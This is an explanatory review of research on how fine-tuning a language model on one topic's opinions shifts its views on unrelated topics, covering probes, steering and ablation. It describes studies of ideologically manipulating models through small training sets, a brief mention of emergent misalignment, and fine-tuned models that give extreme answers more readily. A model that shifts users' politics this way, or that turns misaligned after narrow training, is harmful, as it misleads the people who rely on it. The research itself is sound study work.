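# How Opinions on Different Topics Are Linked Inside Language Models

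## Opinions, activations and possible shared causes

Cross-topic coupling occurs when changing a language model's opinions on one topic, through training or another method, also changes its opinions on topics that nobody targeted. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models that companies have trained further to answer questions. Businesses and researchers often retrain these models for narrow tasks, which can shift their answers on quite different subjects. Researchers are still studying how this shift happens inside the network.

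In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) prepared two sets of answers to the same 200 economics questions. One set favoured free markets and low spending, the other favoured redistribution, and both were written in dry academic prose. They trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set, then asked both copies about other topics. On criminal justice, which the training answers did not cover, the copy trained on right-wing economics moved 0.32 to the right and the copy trained on left-wing economics moved 0.20 to the left, on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

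### What an opinion is, and how researchers score it

"Opinion" here means a stable tendency in a model's answers and does not imply that the model is convinced of anything. In a footnote to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues similarly explain that they use the word for brevity and take the answers to reflect the people involved in the model's design.

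Researchers can test whether a model's answers are stable enough to be called opinions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 different questions about the same case, such as whether a patient should have a kidney test or whether a player is the werewolf, and tried to account for all the responses with a single hidden number per case. For the most capable models, the number inferred from some of the responses ranked the remaining ones correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. These cases have factual answers, though, and a model's responses about the death penalty may be less consistent than its responses about kidney disease.

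Researchers score a model's opinions in two main ways. In forced choice, the model picks a lettered option, and researchers record either the letter or the probability the model assigns to each letter. In the other method, the model writes freely and a second language model, called a judge model, rates the text, for instance from 0 for right-wing to 1 for left-wing. The shift on a topic is the mean rating after training minus the mean rating before.

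Judge models have their own political leanings and may score a change of tone as a change of view. Forced-choice questions avoid both problems, but few users talk to a chatbot in that format, and Santurkar and colleagues left open whether opinions given in multiple-choice surveys carry over to ordinary conversation. Graham and colleagues used both methods and found the same general pattern with each.

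### Inside the network

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, for each token position. Researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

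h_next = h + attention(h) + feedforward(h + attention(h)).

Researchers can analyze the network because its parts add their contributions together, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last vector, which is the sum of the contributions from every earlier part. A researcher can therefore remove one contribution and examine what remains.

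Attention heads move information between positions. According to Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head computes a weight for each position so far, gathers information from those positions in proportion, and adds it to the current one. Material about prisons at the start of a question can reach the point where the answer begins in this way. Feed-forward neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a single number from the vector there, its activation, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by that number. (The word "activations" also covers the residual stream vectors themselves.)

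A direction is a vector v in the same space as the stream. The product h·v measures how far h extends along v, and researchers read it as the strength of some property, such as how left-wing the coming answer will be. Each neuron also adds to the stream along one direction. But networks represent more properties than they have neurons, so single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the direction for one property may draw on thousands of neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these mixed properties. These auxiliary networks re-express activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time.

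Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples. It adjusts the weights, the numbers that define the network's computations, so that the example answers become more probable. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, so that the layer computes with W + BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix and r = 64, LoRA trains 512,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The correction can change the matrix's output only along r directions, which narrows the search for what caused an opinion to spread from one topic to another.

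Graham and colleagues repeated their experiment on Gemma-3, an open model from Google, using LoRA (r = 64). Outsiders cannot inspect the activations of GPT-4.1, so independent work on causes has to use models with public weights.

### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple, usually linear, model that researchers train to predict a label from activations, such as whether the network's next answer will lean left. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it, as Zhang and colleagues warn. A probe can also succeed by relying on a side cue, such as party names in the question.

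Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations h while the model generates text, so that h becomes h + αv. The value of α sets the strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. *CBMAS* (2026) treats steering as a continuous process across values of α and across layers. This is sensible because a single strong push can garble the output and provide little evidence about opinions.

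In ablation, researchers remove a component and measure what changes. To ablate a direction v of length 1, they replace the activation vector h with h − (h·v)v, which is zero along v because (h·v) − (h·v)(v·v) = 0. For example, if h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and α = 2, steering changes h to h + αv = (5, 4), while ablating v changes it to (0, 4). To ablate a neuron, researchers set its activation to zero or to its average.

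Activation patching copies chosen activations from one run or model into another to see whether a behaviour transfers too. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Meng and colleagues added noise to the words "Space Needle" in a prompt, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored activations from the noise-free run one location at a time to find which ones brought the answer back. To study opinions, one could copy activations from a retrained model into the original and check whether the original then expresses the new view on policing.

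The last three methods can test for mediation, which a probe alone cannot show. A component mediates an effect when the effect passes through it, so that blocking the component reduces the effect. A shared component is any direction, neuron set or feature that might be the common cause of opinion changes on several topics. To show that one mediates the spread of opinion changes from economics to criminal justice, a researcher would block it in the retrained model and check that the criminal justice answers move back towards what they were before retraining, while the model otherwise works as before.

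### Why opinions might be linked at all

People's opinions on different topics are correlated. An American who wants lower taxes is more likely than average to want tougher sentencing, though neither view implies the other. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa et al., 2025) points out that logic connects some beliefs, while upbringing and social contagion connect others. A language model trained to predict people's writing can reduce its error by learning these correlations, whatever their cause.

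Malone and colleagues tested how well existing models use the links between a person's opinions on different topics. They used data from Debate.org, where users voted for a side in debates on topics from euthanasia to chess. For each of 5,775 users, they took the oldest 80 per cent of the stances as context, removed any that nearly duplicated a test question, and asked nine open models to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by macro F1, which averages performance on "agree" and "disagree" and is near 50 for guessing. The models averaged 50.5 with no information about the user, 56.0 with a demographic profile, 56.5 with the user's earlier stances and 57.8 with both.

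These gains are small. The models pick up some of the links between stances, but a person's earlier opinions leave most of the next one unexplained. In politics, earlier stances gave little or no advantage over the demographic profile. The paper presents this as evidence that group membership drives political views, but a profile could include the user's declared political ideology, as the sample prompt shows. A label like "libertarian" already summarizes many stances, so the result may reflect how well one label captures political opinions more than the influence of age or income. The experiment did not test whether a network stores such a label internally.

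Early measurements found the bundles in models' own answers to be loose. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans' responses to 1,498 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. For a question with N ordered options, they scored the match between a model and a group of people as

match = 1 − W/(N − 1),

where W, the Wasserstein distance, is the least total movement of probability along the scale that turns one set of answers into the other. If a whole group picks "a great deal" on a four-option scale and the model puts all its probability one step away, the match is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the model puts everything on "not at all", at the far end, the match is 0.

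They then identified the group that each model matched best across all topics and the group it matched best on each single topic. A model's consistency is the share of topics on which these two groups are the same. Averaged over traits such as religion, income and ideology, consistency ranged from 0.388 to 0.622, and they concluded that the models expressed a "patchwork of disparate opinions". Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were liberal overall but conservative on religion.

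All nine models are long out of date, so this finding describes only older models. The measure also penalizes near-ties. For ada, the most consistent of the nine, the overall match with every ideological group from very conservative to very liberal was between 0.79 and 0.82, so a slight change in a few answers could change which group matches best on a topic. Consistency also describes a model's opinions at only one moment. A model whose opinions match different groups on different topics could still shift all of them together under training.

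### Four candidate explanations

The simplest explanation of cross-topic coupling is a *left-right axis*, a single direction in the model's activations (or a set of neurons with the same function) that represents a general political lean and influences answers on every political topic. Training the model on economics would shift it along this axis and so change its answers on criminal justice too. If this explanation is right, a probe fitted to separate left-leaning from right-leaning answers on economics should also separate them on policing without refitting. Steering along the direction should shift answers on all partisan topics toward the same political side, and removing the direction should reduce the coupling. Neither intervention should much change answers to nonpartisan questions.

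A *persona* is the kind of speaker a model behaves as, with traits and views that tend to occur together in text. On this explanation, the training answers resemble those of a certain sort of person, and the model then answers other questions as that person would. Its tone, tastes and non-political traits should therefore change along with its political views. Much of the evidence for personas comes from emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data such as insecure code.

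A persona could itself lie along a single direction, and on most political questions it would look just like a left-right axis. The two can be distinguished when a speaker holds a mix of left- and right-wing views. When Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a classical-music snob's opinions about music, the model moved right on personal relationships and slightly left on the environment. They attribute this to the persona, since a snobbish music professor is not a typical right-winger. The effect is small and comes from one dataset, but it is hard to explain with a left-right axis alone.

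Another possible cause is *overlapping topic representations*, without a separate component that all topics share. Economics and criminal justice both involve poverty, incentives and the reach of the state, so training that alters how the network handles those ideas will alter its answers on both. If so, coupling should be stronger between closely related topics than between distant ones. Removing any one component should not eliminate it, because economics shares different ideas with policing than with health care.

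*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) offers some support. Its experiment fine-tuned a model on one Pew survey topic at a time and measured how closely the model then matched human answers on the others. The match improved for every pair of topics except one. The paper attributes this to overlap between topics, since some questions about religion are also about politics or gender. But some pairs of topics overlap far more than others, so if overlap were the cause, it would be odd for nearly every pair to improve. The model may instead have learned how people's answers tend to spread over a list of options.

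The shift could come from *a generic change in style or in safety training*. Fine-tuning can make a model blunter or more academic, or make it hedge and refuse less, and a judge model may then score the result as a new opinion. If this were the only cause, neutral topics should shift as much as political ones, and left-wing and right-wing data in the same format should push the model in the same direction. The second prediction fails in the economics case, where training on two sets of answers to the same questions made the copies of GPT-4.1 diverge. Style may still account for part of the shift. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the right-wing answers in the tone of a chat assistant and kept the content, the shift on criminal justice shrank from 0.32 to 0.11.

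## Training on one topic and measuring the others

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) measured how far political opinions spread to other topics after fine-tuning on a single one. It covered six topics in American politics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. OpenAI's GPT-4 generated about 1,000 new questions per topic from Pew survey questions, then wrote a short left-leaning answer and a short right-leaning answer to each, without naming either side. The resulting dataset, IdeoINST, has about 6,000 questions.

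A question about immigrants' wages is also about the economy, so before training on a topic they had GPT-3.5 screen out any question related to the other five. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 and of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, each on one topic and one side. GPT-4 labelled every new answer left, neutral or right, and a model's score on a topic was

S = (share of right-leaning answers) − (share of left-leaning answers),

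which runs from −1 to 1. The shift is S after training minus S before. These are the scores of GPT-3.5 before and after training on economics alone, calculated from the shares of answers that the paper reports:

| Topic tested | Original model | After right-wing economics | After left-wing economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.11 | +0.83 | −0.79 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.85 | +0.45 | −0.96 |
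| Immigration | −0.29 | +0.78 | −0.84 |
| Race | −0.82 | +0.70 | −0.97 |
| Science | −0.52 | +0.34 | −0.62 |

Training on right-wing economics moved the model from the left of the scale to the right on all five topics. The leftward shifts were smaller on gender and race because the original model was already close to −1 on those topics.

The training answers did not have to be very partisan to shift the model's opinions on other topics. GPT-4 classed only 35 per cent of the "right-leaning" science answers as right-leaning, and nearly all the rest as neutral. Yet GPT-3.5 trained on those answers scored +0.88 on guns, almost as high as the copy trained on right-wing answers about guns (+0.92). Science policy and gun control seem to share too few ideas to explain this.

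The shifts in Llama-2 were less uniform. Training on right-wing immigration answers moved it 0.64 to the right on race and 0.48 to the right on economics, but 0.20 to the left on guns. Training on right-wing gun answers barely changed its immigration and science scores.

The prompt in this experiment asked for an answer with "a distinct political ideology". The scores therefore record which side a model takes when asked to take one, and may overstate the political lean a user would see in ordinary conversation. The prompt also makes a score near zero misleading. Chen and colleagues describe the original Llama-2 as relatively neutral on immigration, but 50 per cent of its answers were left-leaning, 48 per cent right-leaning and 2 per cent neutral.

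GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the results, so it may simply have recognized its own partisan phrases. A test to check this gave the models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online political questionnaire, and used Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. GPT-3.5 still shifted right by 0.63 to 0.89 or left by 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the training topic. Llama-2 shifted clearly to the left (0.52 to 0.71) but much less to the right (0.03 to 0.34). So the effect does not depend on one judge or one set of questions, although the rightward shift is weak in Llama-2, the smaller model.

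### Training data with less obvious politics

The 200 training answers in the economics experiment by Graham and colleagues read like textbook prose. This makes it less likely that the model learned only to act like a partisan, as a model trained on partisan answers about race might. Graham and colleagues also built datasets that a business might use: 62 practical questions on finance, answered with a right-wing or a left-wing slant, and 50 pieces of workplace advice from a consultant who stresses diversity and inclusion. Two more datasets each contained 100 chatty answers about musical taste, one from a country-music fan and the other from a fan of pop, indie and hip-hop.

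For a prompt p and a dimension of opinion k, they define the shift as

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model),

where s̄ is the judge's mean rating over repeated answers to the same prompt. Since 0 is right and 1 is left, a fall from 0.60 to 0.40 gives a Δ of −0.20, a move to the right. The IdeoINST scores have the opposite sign. *Breadth* is the range of categories in which the mean Δ differs significantly from zero.

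GPT-4.1 moved by −0.19 on average after training on the right-wing economics data and by +0.17 after the left-wing data. The finance questions produced shifts of −0.14 and +0.13. The workplace advice produced a shift of +0.15, close to that of the left-wing economics data, though it had only a quarter as many examples. Both economics sets significantly shifted all ten ideological categories, including health, non-Western politics and politics before 1900. The shifts from the right-wing economics data ranged from −0.13 on cultural taste to −0.32 on criminal justice. The researchers picked the categories by hand, so they may have missed other shifts.

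### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning might shift the judge's ratings regardless of what the training data contained. As a negative control, Graham and colleagues asked 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The ratings barely changed after training on economics.

The political ratings pass this test with the hobby questions, but the ratings in a parallel experiment on food safety don't. In that experiment, the judge rated answers from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous). Training on accurate, scientific answers moved the ratings on hobby questions by −0.27, but those on health questions by only about −0.06. Discussing jigsaw puzzles doesn't require scientific rigour, so the judge was probably responding to a drier tone. The original model was also already close to 0 on health, which left those ratings less room to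 fall.

A third economics dataset contained balanced answers to the same 200 questions. Training on it also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, by 0.11 on criminal justice and by about 0.05 on average. The paper suggests that even balanced economics has right-wing implications relative to the original model. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to be even-handed, which would count as a move to the right because the original leaned slightly left. On economics questions outside the training set, the mean rating fell from 0.54 to 0.50, the exact midpoint, after training on the balanced answers.

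The balanced copy is a better baseline than the original model for measuring the size of the effect, because it was trained on the same questions in the same academic format. Compared with the balanced copy, training on right-wing economics moved GPT-4.1 by about −0.15 on average over the ten categories, and training on left-wing economics moved it by about +0.25. The effect remains, but the left-wing data's effect now looks stronger.

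### Prompting with the same examples

A model can also pick up a slant from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Graham and colleagues put five of the training questions and answers into the original model's instructions and told it to continue in the same "style, perspective, and values across all topics". They repeated this with five different random draws. *Amplification* is the gap between the two shifts:

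amplification = Δ(fine-tuned) − Δ(prompted).

On new economics questions, right-wing examples moved the answers by almost the same amount whether they were used in the prompt (−0.22) or for fine-tuning (−0.23). On the ten other categories, the right-wing prompt had almost no average effect (−0.01), while fine-tuning moved the answers by −0.21. On criminal justice, the prompt moved the answers 0.11 to the left. Left-wing examples moved the answers on the other categories with both methods, by an average of +0.15 with prompting and +0.20 with fine-tuning.

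The paper recommends prompting as a quick way to preview which direction fine-tuning will push a model. That works for left-wing economics, but prompting with the right-wing data wrongly suggests that fine-tuning on it would change nothing outside economics. One plausible reason is that GPT-4.1's default answers lean left, and a few examples in a prompt can't override that default on subjects they don't mention, while fine-tuning changes the default itself. If so, explaining fine-tuning's effect on other topics requires studying how the weight changes affect the activations, because studying how a model processes partisan examples may not reveal the cause.

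### Extreme answers

Graham and colleagues also wrote 85 prompts to draw out extreme right-wing views, such as racist pseudoscience, and 85 to draw out extreme left-wing views, such as support for revolutionary violence. A judge scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.09 on the right-wing prompts and 0.11 on the left-wing ones. After training on right-wing economics, the model scored 0.28 on the right-wing prompts and 0.31 on the left-wing ones. After training on left-wing economics, it scored 0.17 and 0.37.

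Training on right-wing economics raised left-wing extremity slightly more than right-wing extremity. Many of these prompts encourage an extreme answer, for instance by treating a bigoted claim as common ground, so a high score may only show that the model has become easier to push into extreme answers. The result for the balanced data fits this interpretation, since training on it also raised the right-wing score to 0.28. In a later run with more answers per prompt, the balanced data produced a lower score than the right-wing data, but one still well above the original.

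Eight neutral prompts, which only name a group or a topic and ask what the model thinks of it, give cleaner evidence. The original model and the balanced copy never gave extreme answers, the left-wing copy gave them 1 per cent of the time, and the right-wing copy 28 per cent. The estimate is rough because there were only eight prompts (the 95 per cent interval runs from 7 to 48 per cent), but here the political content of the data clearly made a difference. Both economics copies kept their general ability, scoring within one percentage point of the original's 94.6 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

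### Weaker results in other tests

The effect shrinks on Gemma-3 and on survey questions. The second of these tests takes the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues used and subtracts a model's match with Republicans from its match with Democrats. This table gives shifts from the original model, with negative numbers for moves to the right:

| Test | Right-wing economics | Balanced economics | Left-wing economics |
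|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, free answers rated by a judge | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3, share of left-wing options chosen | −0.18 | −0.07 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4.1, Democratic minus Republican match | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.03 |

In Gemma-3's free answers, the balanced data moved the model further right than the right-wing data did. By that measure alone, training on right-wing economics had no effect beyond making the model more even-handed. When the model had to choose between two options, the three datasets fell into the expected order and the rightward shift was more than four times as large. Researchers looking for the internal cause in Gemma-3 or a similar open model therefore have a modest effect to work with, and whether they find it will depend partly on how they measure opinions.

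The small survey shifts are easier to explain, because a model's match with Democrats can't differ from its match with Republicans by more than the two parties differ from each other. The measure therefore hardly moves on questions where the parties agree. It did move on some topics, including gun policy, where the left-wing copy was 0.21 closer to Democrats than to Republicans in Pew's 2020 survey and the right-wing copy was 0.03 closer to Republicans. The two copies were indistinguishable on automation.

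Graham and colleagues then diluted each economics set with an equal number of ordinary answers about programming and everyday tasks. Training on the left-wing mix still shifted all ten categories, by +0.10 on average, about half the undiluted effect. The rightward effect mostly disappeared, with the average falling to −0.02 and only the environment and science still showing a significant shift.

Chen and colleagues found a more persistent effect. They trained Llama-2 on 1,000 partisan answers about gender mixed with some 52,000 general-purpose examples, and its opinions on other topics still shifted substantially. But they used five times as many political examples as the economics experiment, and their examples were more openly partisan. Neither study varied the number and the partisanship of the examples independently, so it is unclear which of the two makes the effect persist when general-purpose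 examples are added.

### Left and right as words

Graham and colleagues asked 160 questions about physical direction, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road, of GPT-4.1 and copies of it trained on right-wing or left-wing economics. The original model chose right over left 44.5 per cent of the time, compared with 49.0 per cent for the right-wing copy and 36.1 per cent for the left-wing copy. Right-wing training also favoured clockwise over counterclockwise and starboard over port. The choice between east and west stayed at 50 per cent for every copy.

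Part of the link seems to come from the words themselves. The sample economics answers in the paper don't use "left" or "right" as political labels, so the model must have learned to associate free-market views with the word "right" in its earlier training. Retraining then made "right" and words close to it in meaning more likely, even when the question was about a fork in the road. The words "east" and "west" have no such connection with party politics.

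This can't be the main reason that opinions on criminal justice moved. In the forced-choice version of the political questions, GPT-4.1 answered only with the letter A or B, yet the right-wing copy chose the left-wing option 23 per cent of the time and the left-wing copy 84 per cent. The finding does complicate the search for a political direction in the activations, because a direction that separates left-wing from right-wing text may partly represent the words themselves. It may also be specific to GPT-4.1, because Gemma-3's ratings on literal left-right questions never moved by more than 0.024.

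### Movement without a political direction

A model's opinions can also shift after training that doesn't push them towards either side. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Every training example was a question about the model's favourite sports team, with a team's name as the answer. One copy was trained on 98 teams from coastal states, and the other on 99 teams from the American South. Terry predicted that the coastal copy would become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative.

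He registered nine questions in advance, on subjects such as abortion, gay marriage, immigration and the two main parties. The models answered with a single digit from 0 to 9, which rated their support or, for one question, the seriousness of climate change. He recorded the probabilities of the five most likely responses. The original model put more than 95 per cent of its probability on one digit for eight of the nine questions. Both retrained copies spread their probability much more widely, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points.

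The two copies gave similar answers to most questions instead of splitting as predicted, and neither became clearly liberal or conservative. For example, both supported abortion and the right to bear arms more strongly than the original did. Both often gave the immigration enforcement agency ICE a 0, while the original gave it a 5.

Terry offers two explanations for the wider spread in the copies' ratings. The original model tends to deny having opinions, while the training data consists entirely of firm preferences, so the copies may have learned to express opinions of any kind. Alternatively, the training may have damaged the copies, and the extra spread is noise. When he asked the models to explain their most surprising ratings, the replies were sometimes irrelevant or contradictory, which is some evidence of damage. For example, the coastal copy's explanation for rating abortion a 9 was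 "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

The music experiment also used about 100 examples of apolitical preferences. Training on the country-music fan's answers moved GPT-4.1 0.30 to the right on criminal justice, while training on the other fan's answers moved it 0.20 to the left. But those answers expressed attitudes, such as a wish for lyrics that aren't filthy, whereas a bare team name gives very little information about the speaker. The models and training settings differed too, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a regional cue alone isn't enough to move a model's politics in a particular direction.

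### Learning how to fill in a survey

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, training Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on one of eight Pew survey topics brought it closer to people's answers on nearly all the others. The topics included COVID-19, gender, religion, politics and trust in institutions. The largest gains were on trust after training on COVID-19 or politics, and on the culture surrounding technology after training on technology.

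Learning the survey format could explain much of the improvement. Language models often put too much probability on one option, whereas people's answers are spread over several. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the model's raw scores by a single number, τ, before converting them to probabilities. If a model gives two options 90 and 10 per cent, τ = 2 changes them to 75 and 25 per cent. The order of the options stays the same, and τ contains no information about any topic.

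With the topics pooled, using one value of τ for every question reduced the average distance between the model's answers and people's from 0.22 to 0.17. Full fine-tuning reduced it to 0.13 on new questions. More than half of the gain from fine-tuning is therefore possible without the model learning anything about opinions. Fine-tuning also made the model less certain and less accurate on multiple-choice general knowledge questions, as one would expect if it had learned to spread probability over the letters A, B, C and D regardless of the question. Its free-form answers did not noticeably change.

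The heatmap has no control for this. A researcher could apply temperature scaling before comparing the topics, or train on Pew questions with their answer distributions shuffled among them, which would teach the format without the opinions. Any improvement beyond those baselines would be better evidence of linked opinions. The especially large gains between related topics may well remain, since learning the format wouldn't explain why training on COVID-19 answers helps most with trust. The near-universal improvement is weak evidence of a shared political component, and matching the average American more closely isn't a move to the left or the right anyway.

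### What an internal account has to explain

The best-established finding is that training a model on opposite answers to the same questions usually moves its other opinions in opposite directions, provided the answers express a political outlook. Neither a change of style nor damage from fine-tuning could cause this alone.

The size of the shift is harder to explain. Training on right-wing economics moved GPT-4.1 by 0.23 on new economics questions and by an average of about 0.20 on other topics, so the effect was almost as large outside the trained topic. If opinions spread only through ideas that two topics share, the shift should be much smaller on distant topics. A shared component fits better, provided it also explains why the effect is so much weaker in Gemma-3 and why the rightward shift nearly vanishes under dilution.

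The shifts extend beyond politics, but unevenly. After training on the country-music data, GPT-4.1 moved 0.18 to the right on daily life, while its shift of 0.06 on food and drink was too small to distinguish from zero. A component that represented only party politics would not obviously affect daily habits, but one that also represented the kind of person who has those habits might.

Some cases don't fit a single left-right axis. Training on right-wing immigration answers moved Llama-2 to the left on guns, and training on the classical-music snob's opinions moved GPT-4.1 right on some subjects and left on others. The clearest case is the food-safety experiment, in which training on pseudoscientific answers about food raised GPT-4.1's extremity score to 0.63 on the right-wing prompts and 0.60 on the left-wing ones. No single movement along a left-right axis could do both. That model also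 lost 16 percentage points on school mathematics, so general damage may be partly responsible, but a tendency to accept whatever the mainstream rejects would produce the same pattern. Graham and colleagues write on their conference poster that they don't yet know the mechanism, but suspect that the models adopt specific personas.

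## A left-right direction in the activations

Several studies have searched open models for a left-right axis, a single direction that represents political lean on every topic. They give good evidence that a simple probe can decode political leaning from activations, and reasonable evidence that steering along the probe's direction changes what a model writes. None of them tested whether this direction also carries opinion changes from a trained topic to untrained ones, which would require comparing a model before and after fine-tuning on one topic.

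### How researchers find a direction

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect texts or prompts with known political leanings, such as tweets by members of Congress, with the author's party as the label.
2. Run the model on each text and record its activations, usually at the last token, where attention has been able to gather information from the whole text.
3. Find a direction that separates the two sides, either by training a probe or by subtracting the average left-wing activation from the average right-wing one.
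4. Do this separately for each layer or attention head, and keep the ones that separate the sides best.
5. Test the result on material that played no part in the fitting.

Training a probe and subtracting averages can give quite different directions. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and right-wing texts averaged 1 higher than left-wing texts on both. Within each group of texts, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second has one of 5, perhaps because the second also depends on a text's length or subject. Subtracting the averages gives the direction (1, 1), which weights both coordinates equally, so noise in the second obscures the political difference. A trained probe puts almost all its weight on the first. If the noise is normally distributed and independent, the probe ranks a random right-wing text above a random left-wing one 92 per cent of the time,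 while the difference of averages does so only 61 per cent of the time.

Matched pairs reduce this noise. If every left-wing statement is paired with a right-wing one on the same subject, whatever the two have in common cancels out in the subtraction.

How strongly a probe's accuracy supports coupling depends on what the probe is tested on. A probe that works on new legislators or new tweets may still be combining separate cues for abortion, taxes and guns. A stricter test uses topics that were absent from the data used to fit the probe.

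### Probes trained on legislators' votes

Political scientists often place members of the US Congress on a left-right scale using DW-NOMINATE, a score they calculate from votes. They start with a table of whether each legislator voted yes, voted no or abstained on each bill. A statistical model then places the legislators and the possible outcomes of each vote in the same space, so that legislators tend to vote for the outcome nearer to them. Legislators who usually vote together end up close together. The first dimension of this space runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and summarizes positions on a broad range of issues.

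Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for this dimension in three small chat models: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. They prompted each model to generate a statement by each of 552 politicians (the members of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president) and started its answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations at that point, before the model had written any of the statement. The prompts did not mention any political issue.

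Each model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads, so they fitted 1,024 probes per model. For a head with activation x, the probe predicts a politician's score as θ·x. Ridge regression chooses the weights θ that minimize

Σ(y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖²,

where y is the true score, the sum runs over politicians, and λ penalizes large weights so that the probe doesn't simply memorize its examples. They fitted the probes on half the politicians, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

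The measure of success was Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when the order is identical. The best single head reached 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15. Small neural networks did about as well as the linear probes, which suggests that a linear probe captures most of the information about ideology in each head.

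Much of this accuracy could come from party membership, because Republicans and Democrats barely overlap on DW-NOMINATE. If the parties were equal in size and did not overlap at all, a probe that separated them perfectly but ranked the members of each party at random would score about 0.75. If its rankings instead had a correlation of r within each party, the overall correlation would be 0.75 + 0.25r, so a result of 0.85 corresponds to r = 0.4. The probes probably contain some information about how conservative a particular Republican is, but less than a reader might infer from the headline figures. Comparing the results with those for shuffled scores can't show how much of the accuracy comes from party membership, because shuffling also destroys the party pattern.

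### From Congress to newspapers and foreign parties

A probe might also succeed because the model has memorized facts about famous politicians. To test whether the direction was more general, Kim and colleagues replaced the politicians with 400 American news outlets, such as Fox News and CNN. Without retraining the probes, they compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically balanced panels score articles. The correlations were 0.798 for Llama-2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. The direction therefore isn't specific to politicians, although people associate many outlets with a party too.

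The same Llama-2 probes did less well on 411 political parties around the world, with an overall correlation of 0.531 between their predictions and the parties' left-right scores. The correlation was very high in New Zealand (0.920), Australia (0.916), Canada (0.883) and the United Kingdom (0.845), but weak or negative in some other countries. A direction learned from Congress seems to represent left and right as English-speaking countries understand them, or at least a version that Llama-2 knows best from English text.

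In a computer science paper at Brown University, Nourji (2026) asks whether the attention heads that best predict left-right position in the European Parliament are the same ones as for Congress. Even if they were all the same, that would not prove that the model uses one political direction, because a head's activation in Llama-2 has 128 dimensions, enough for a Congress direction and an unrelated European one. A stricter test is to apply the Congress probe to European politicians without refitting it.

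### Steering on specific issues

Kim and colleagues then used the probe weights θ to change the models' text. At each step of generation, they replaced a head's activation x with x + ασθ, where σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations. A positive α pushes toward the conservative side. They did this to between 16 and 96 of the most predictive heads at once and had the models write statements on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and climate change. GPT-4o rated the 1,134 statements for political slant. On a sample of 21, its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters, some from each party and some from neither.

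Larger values of α produced more conservative text in all three models. With at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. The slant moved in the expected direction on all nine issues, most reliably on immigration and abortion, and more weakly on free speech and trust in science. Since the probes' training prompts named no issues, the direction must be connected to something the models use when they write about each issue.

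Steering also worked on two events that happened after Llama-2's training data ends, a 2023 strike by American car workers and the passage of a law promoting nuclear energy. The researchers gave the model a neutral list of facts about each event. The correlation between α and slant was 0.470 for the strike and 0.479 for the law, with 21 statements on each. In the published examples, Llama-2 supported the nuclear law in both directions of steering, but its reasons changed. It wrote about climate change and marginalized communities when steered left, and about dependence on Russia and China when steered right. A rating of political slant can therefore change a lot even when the model's position on the policy stays the same.

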